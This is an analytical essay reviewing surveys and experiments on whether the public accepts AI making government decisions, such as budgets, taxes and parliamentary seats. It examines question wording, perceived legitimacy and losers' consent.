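Before giving AI power over taxes or contracts, a government would probably want to know what the public thought. Surveys and experiments can measure perceived legitimacy, but some social scientists treat this as legitimacy itself. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) cites Ted Gurr's definition, under which a government is legitimate to the extent that its subjects regard it as proper and worth supporting. By that definition, a government could become more legitimate by hiding its mistakes. If it hid the fact that its tax system overcharged a religious minority, the system might be popular, but it would still wrong the people it overcharged.

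What people believe still matters, because taxpayers who think a tax is rightful are more likely to pay it willingly. A government may therefore need more coercion to raise the same money through a system that most people reject. People's objections may also point to a real fault in the system. If the teacher calls an AI's decision unfair because nobody will explain it to her, she is describing the problem that worried Danaher, and a survey can measure how many people share her objection.

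### A quarter in 2019, half in 2021

The best-known figures come from *European Tech Insights 2019* (2019), a report by the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain. In January 2019 the centre used an online panel to ask 2,576 adults in eight European countries how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". 25% were somewhat or totally in favour.

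IE University's press release, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, goes further than the survey question, which didn't mention politicians. Someone could accept AI making some important decisions and still want politicians to make the rest. The 25% figure is also puzzling, because the national results averaged 29% and only Portugal, at 19%, was below 25%. The highest was 43%, in the Netherlands.

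In January 2021 the centre surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the United States. This time it asked about "reducing the number of national parliamentarians" and giving their seats to an AI algorithm that would have access to people's data "to maximise your interests". *European Tech Insights 2021* (Center for the Governance of Change, 2021) reports that 51% of Europeans, 40% of Americans and 75% of Chinese respondents were in favour. The press release, IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, again exaggerates, since the proposal would have replaced only some MPs.

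The 2021 question combined several proposals, so people who only wanted fewer parliamentarians had a reason to say yes, whatever they thought of AI. It also assumed that the algorithm would serve each respondent's interests, which is one of the main things a sceptic would doubt.

Six countries took part in both surveys:

| Country | In favour, 2019 question | In favour, 2021 question |
|---|---|---|
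| France | 25% | 52% |
| Germany | 31% | 46% |
| Italy | 28% | 59% |
| Netherlands | 43% | 44% |
| Spain | 26% | 66% |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 31% |

With about 250 to 320 people per country, chance could move each figure by five or six points, but it can't explain a 40-point rise in Spain. The Covid-19 pandemic began between the two surveys and may have changed some people's minds, but the Dutch and British figures hardly moved. The simplest explanation for much of the rise elsewhere is that the second question proposed having fewer politicians.

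The centre's researchers also suspected that distrust of politicians explained the answers. In 2019 its director, Diego Rubio, said support for AI "probably" reflected growing mistrust. Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021) quotes his colleague Oscar Jonsson on a decades-long decline of belief in democracy. Europeans in the 2021 survey ranked ending corruption first among ways to improve people's belief in democracy. None of this shows that the people who distrusted politicians were the ones who wanted AI. Distrust also doesn't explain the 2019 results well, because the Dutch were the keenest on AI and usually report more trust in their government than Spaniards or Italians do.

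Other answers in the 2021 survey are a reason to doubt that half of Europeans want AI to rule them. Even after the centre told them that AI was often more accurate, only about a third of Europeans chose it over a human to decide on their welfare payments or a work visa. A quarter chose it for a mortgage, and no more than a fifth for bail or a medical diagnosis.

### Who should divide the EU budget?

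Starke and Lünich tested how people's views depend on who makes the decision. In April 2019, they randomly assigned 572 members of a German-language online panel to read one of three accounts of how the EU might divide its annual budget. In the first, EU politicians decided, as they do now. In the second, an AI system decided alone. In the third, AI suggested decisions and politicians passed them. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending, so the accounts differed only in how the EU had reached the decision.

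Participants then rated several aspects of legitimacy on five-point scales. They rated how much citizens could influence the decision (input legitimacy) and whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate (throughput legitimacy). They also rated whether the decision would achieve its goals, such as protecting the environment, and whether they accepted it (output legitimacy).

| Compared with politicians deciding alone | AI decides alone | AI suggests and politicians decide |
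|---|---|---|
| Citizens' influence | 0.49 lower | 0.26 lower |
| Quality of the process | 0.35 lower | No significant difference |
| Achieving the goals | 0.22 lower | No significant difference |
| Accepting the decision | 0.35 lower | No significant difference |

Keeping politicians in charge therefore preserved most, but not all, of the perceived legitimacy. Participants thought citizens had less influence when AI made the suggestions, even when elected politicians had the final say. They rated citizens' influence low under the existing process too, at 1.9 out of 5.

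People thought the same budget was less likely to achieve its goals if an AI had chosen it than if politicians had, although the researchers had expected the opposite. An AI that really made better decisions might therefore get little credit for them, at least at first.

The participants were unpaid volunteers, and 59% had a university-level education, so they don't represent Germany, let alone the EU. They took part more than three years before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people. They also couldn't tell from the third account whether politicians would examine the AI's suggestions or simply sign them, which would matter a great deal in practice.

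### Which decisions, and how much power

More recent surveys also find that people accept AI much more readily for some kinds of work than for others. In a June 2025 survey of 5,023 American adults, the Pew Research Center (2025) found that 74% thought AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and 70% in searching for financial crimes. But 60% opposed any role for it in deciding how to govern the country, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025), and 66% said it should not judge whether two people could fall in love.

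In these answers, people seem to care more about whether a task is analytical or depends on values than about whether it is personal or public. Most Americans accept AI's help in searching for financial crimes, which is partly the state's work and can put people in prison, but most want AI kept out of love, which is about as personal as a choice can be. This fits the view that AI's success with some personal choices is weak evidence about other choices.

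*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen, 2024) reports three studies in which British respondents were similarly more accepting of AI where decisions were less ideologically charged. Respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts, and preferred it to advise them rather than decide by itself.

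Surveys about trust can make people seem much more willing to give AI power than they are. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* (2025), 58% of people surveyed around the world trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people trust AI more that government and social media* (2026) adds that only family doctors and public research institutions ranked higher for trust. But when the project asked directly, only 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives could. The teacher might trust a chatbot to explain a tax form and doubt a minister's promises, but still not want the chatbot to set the tax.

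The Collective Intelligence Project describes the 58% inconsistently across its pages. *Democracy and AI* gives it as the share who agreed that AI could make better decisions than local representatives, which is a much stronger claim. The lower figure has a clearer source, a survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries. The project says its participants strongly preferred AI that helps them make their own informed choices. Only 28% of participants in the project's surveys thought AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

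Differences between countries are harder to interpret. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2020 survey of 142 countries that found an East-West divide in views of AI decision-making. The 75% support in China fits this, but Chinese voters don't directly elect the national legislature, so they would lose less influence than Swedish voters would if an algorithm were given some of the seats. In the same survey, about 47% of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers.

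In a conjoint experiment, researchers show people invented proposals that differ in several ways at once and see which features win support. This separates the effects of the features better than a single question can. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method in seven countries, but its proposals were for regulating AI rather than for using it to govern. People generally put safety before innovation and preferred public regulation to companies regulating themselves. They would presumably want similar public control over any AI that helped to govern them.

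### More trust, less control

A UK experiment shows how quickly support for AI in government can change. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analysed responses from 1,198 people who each read about tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. For each area, the researchers randomly chose whether to describe officials doing the work as they do now, or AI doing routine tasks and bringing benefits. Some of the AI descriptions added the risk that the government might lose the skills to manage without AI, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that nobody might be able to see how it reached them.

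When people read only about the benefits, their trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but their sense that people were losing control over important decisions also rose by 0.36 points. When they read about any of the risks as well, trust fell below its level for human officials, and the sense of lost control rose much further, from 4.14 to about 5.4. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

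The effects were similar for tax, welfare and bail, although bail decisions can keep people in jail. This is consistent with the evidence that people distinguish between technical and value-laden decisions, because the AI did routine work in all three areas.

The comparison was a little unfair to AI because nobody read a matching warning about human officials, who can also be biased, secretive or hard to challenge. So it doesn't show that people would prefer officials if they knew the faults of both, but it suggests that early approval of AI in government may not last. Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success", where a useful system spreads, people learn more about its risks, and trust falls after the government has come to depend on it.

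### From personal use to public power

None of these surveys and experiments provides a good test of whether people who use AI for personal choices are readier to accept it in government. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that two-thirds of people use AI for emotional support at least monthly, but comparing this with the 37% who think AI would make better decisions than their representatives can't show whether the two are linked. If two-thirds of a country used AI this way, 37% of users and 37% of everyone else could hold that view, which would mean there was no link, or 50% of users and 11% of everyone else could, which would mean there was a strong one.

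Even a strong link between personal AI use and support for AI in government could be due to age. In IE University's 2021 survey, more than 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 supported giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm, while most people over 55 opposed it. If younger people also use chatbots more, the link could appear even if using them didn't change anyone's views. A better test would be to give randomly chosen people a useful AI adviser for several months, then compare their views on AI in government with those of people who hadn't received one.

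Letting AI choose music or films could plausibly make people more willing to accept it in government, because people in Biswas and colleagues' experiment carried their confidence in an assistant from one task to another. But this would explain their acceptance without justifying it, since someone who trusts an AI with tax policy because it chose good films could be making a mistake.

### Accepting a decision that goes against you

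People answering a survey usually imagine an AI that works, and may also imagine one whose decisions they would like, especially if they are told it would maximise their interests. A better test is whether they would still accept the AI after it closed a hospital near their home or raised their taxes. Political scientists call people's willingness to accept a decision they opposed "losers' consent", and democracies depend on it after every election.

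Participants in the EU budget experiment only read about a possible procedure and lost nothing by it, so the experiment didn't measure how people react to decisions they disagree with. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) came closer by exposing every participant to decisions that went against their stated views. The study recruited 181 people online and presented them with proposals on subjects such as the minimum wage and hiring foreign workers.

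Some participants had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and opinions. Some also used a display that showed an AI's prediction of how much each interviewee would support a proposal and let them hear recordings of interviewees describing relevant experiences. People who used the display saw the process as more legitimate and reported more trust and a better understanding of others' views. The display didn't consistently make them more willing to engage with those people, because hearing other views sometimes drew attention to the divisions between them.

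This suggests that AI can help people accept decisions that go against them, but it doesn't show that they would accept such decisions from an AI. The software interviewed people and predicted their opinions, while the study presented the simulated decisions as the result of a majority vote. Nobody's wages changed either, so participants could accept the result without losing anything.

A council could run a more realistic test with small grants to sports clubs. It could publish the same criteria for everyone, randomly assign each application to officials or an AI system, and tell each club which had decided. If clubs rejected by the AI appealed more often than those rejected by officials, or were less likely to apply again, that would be better evidence about acceptance than their answers to a survey. The council would need to offer all the clubs a proper appeal, and the outcomes would also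 show how many complaints were justified.
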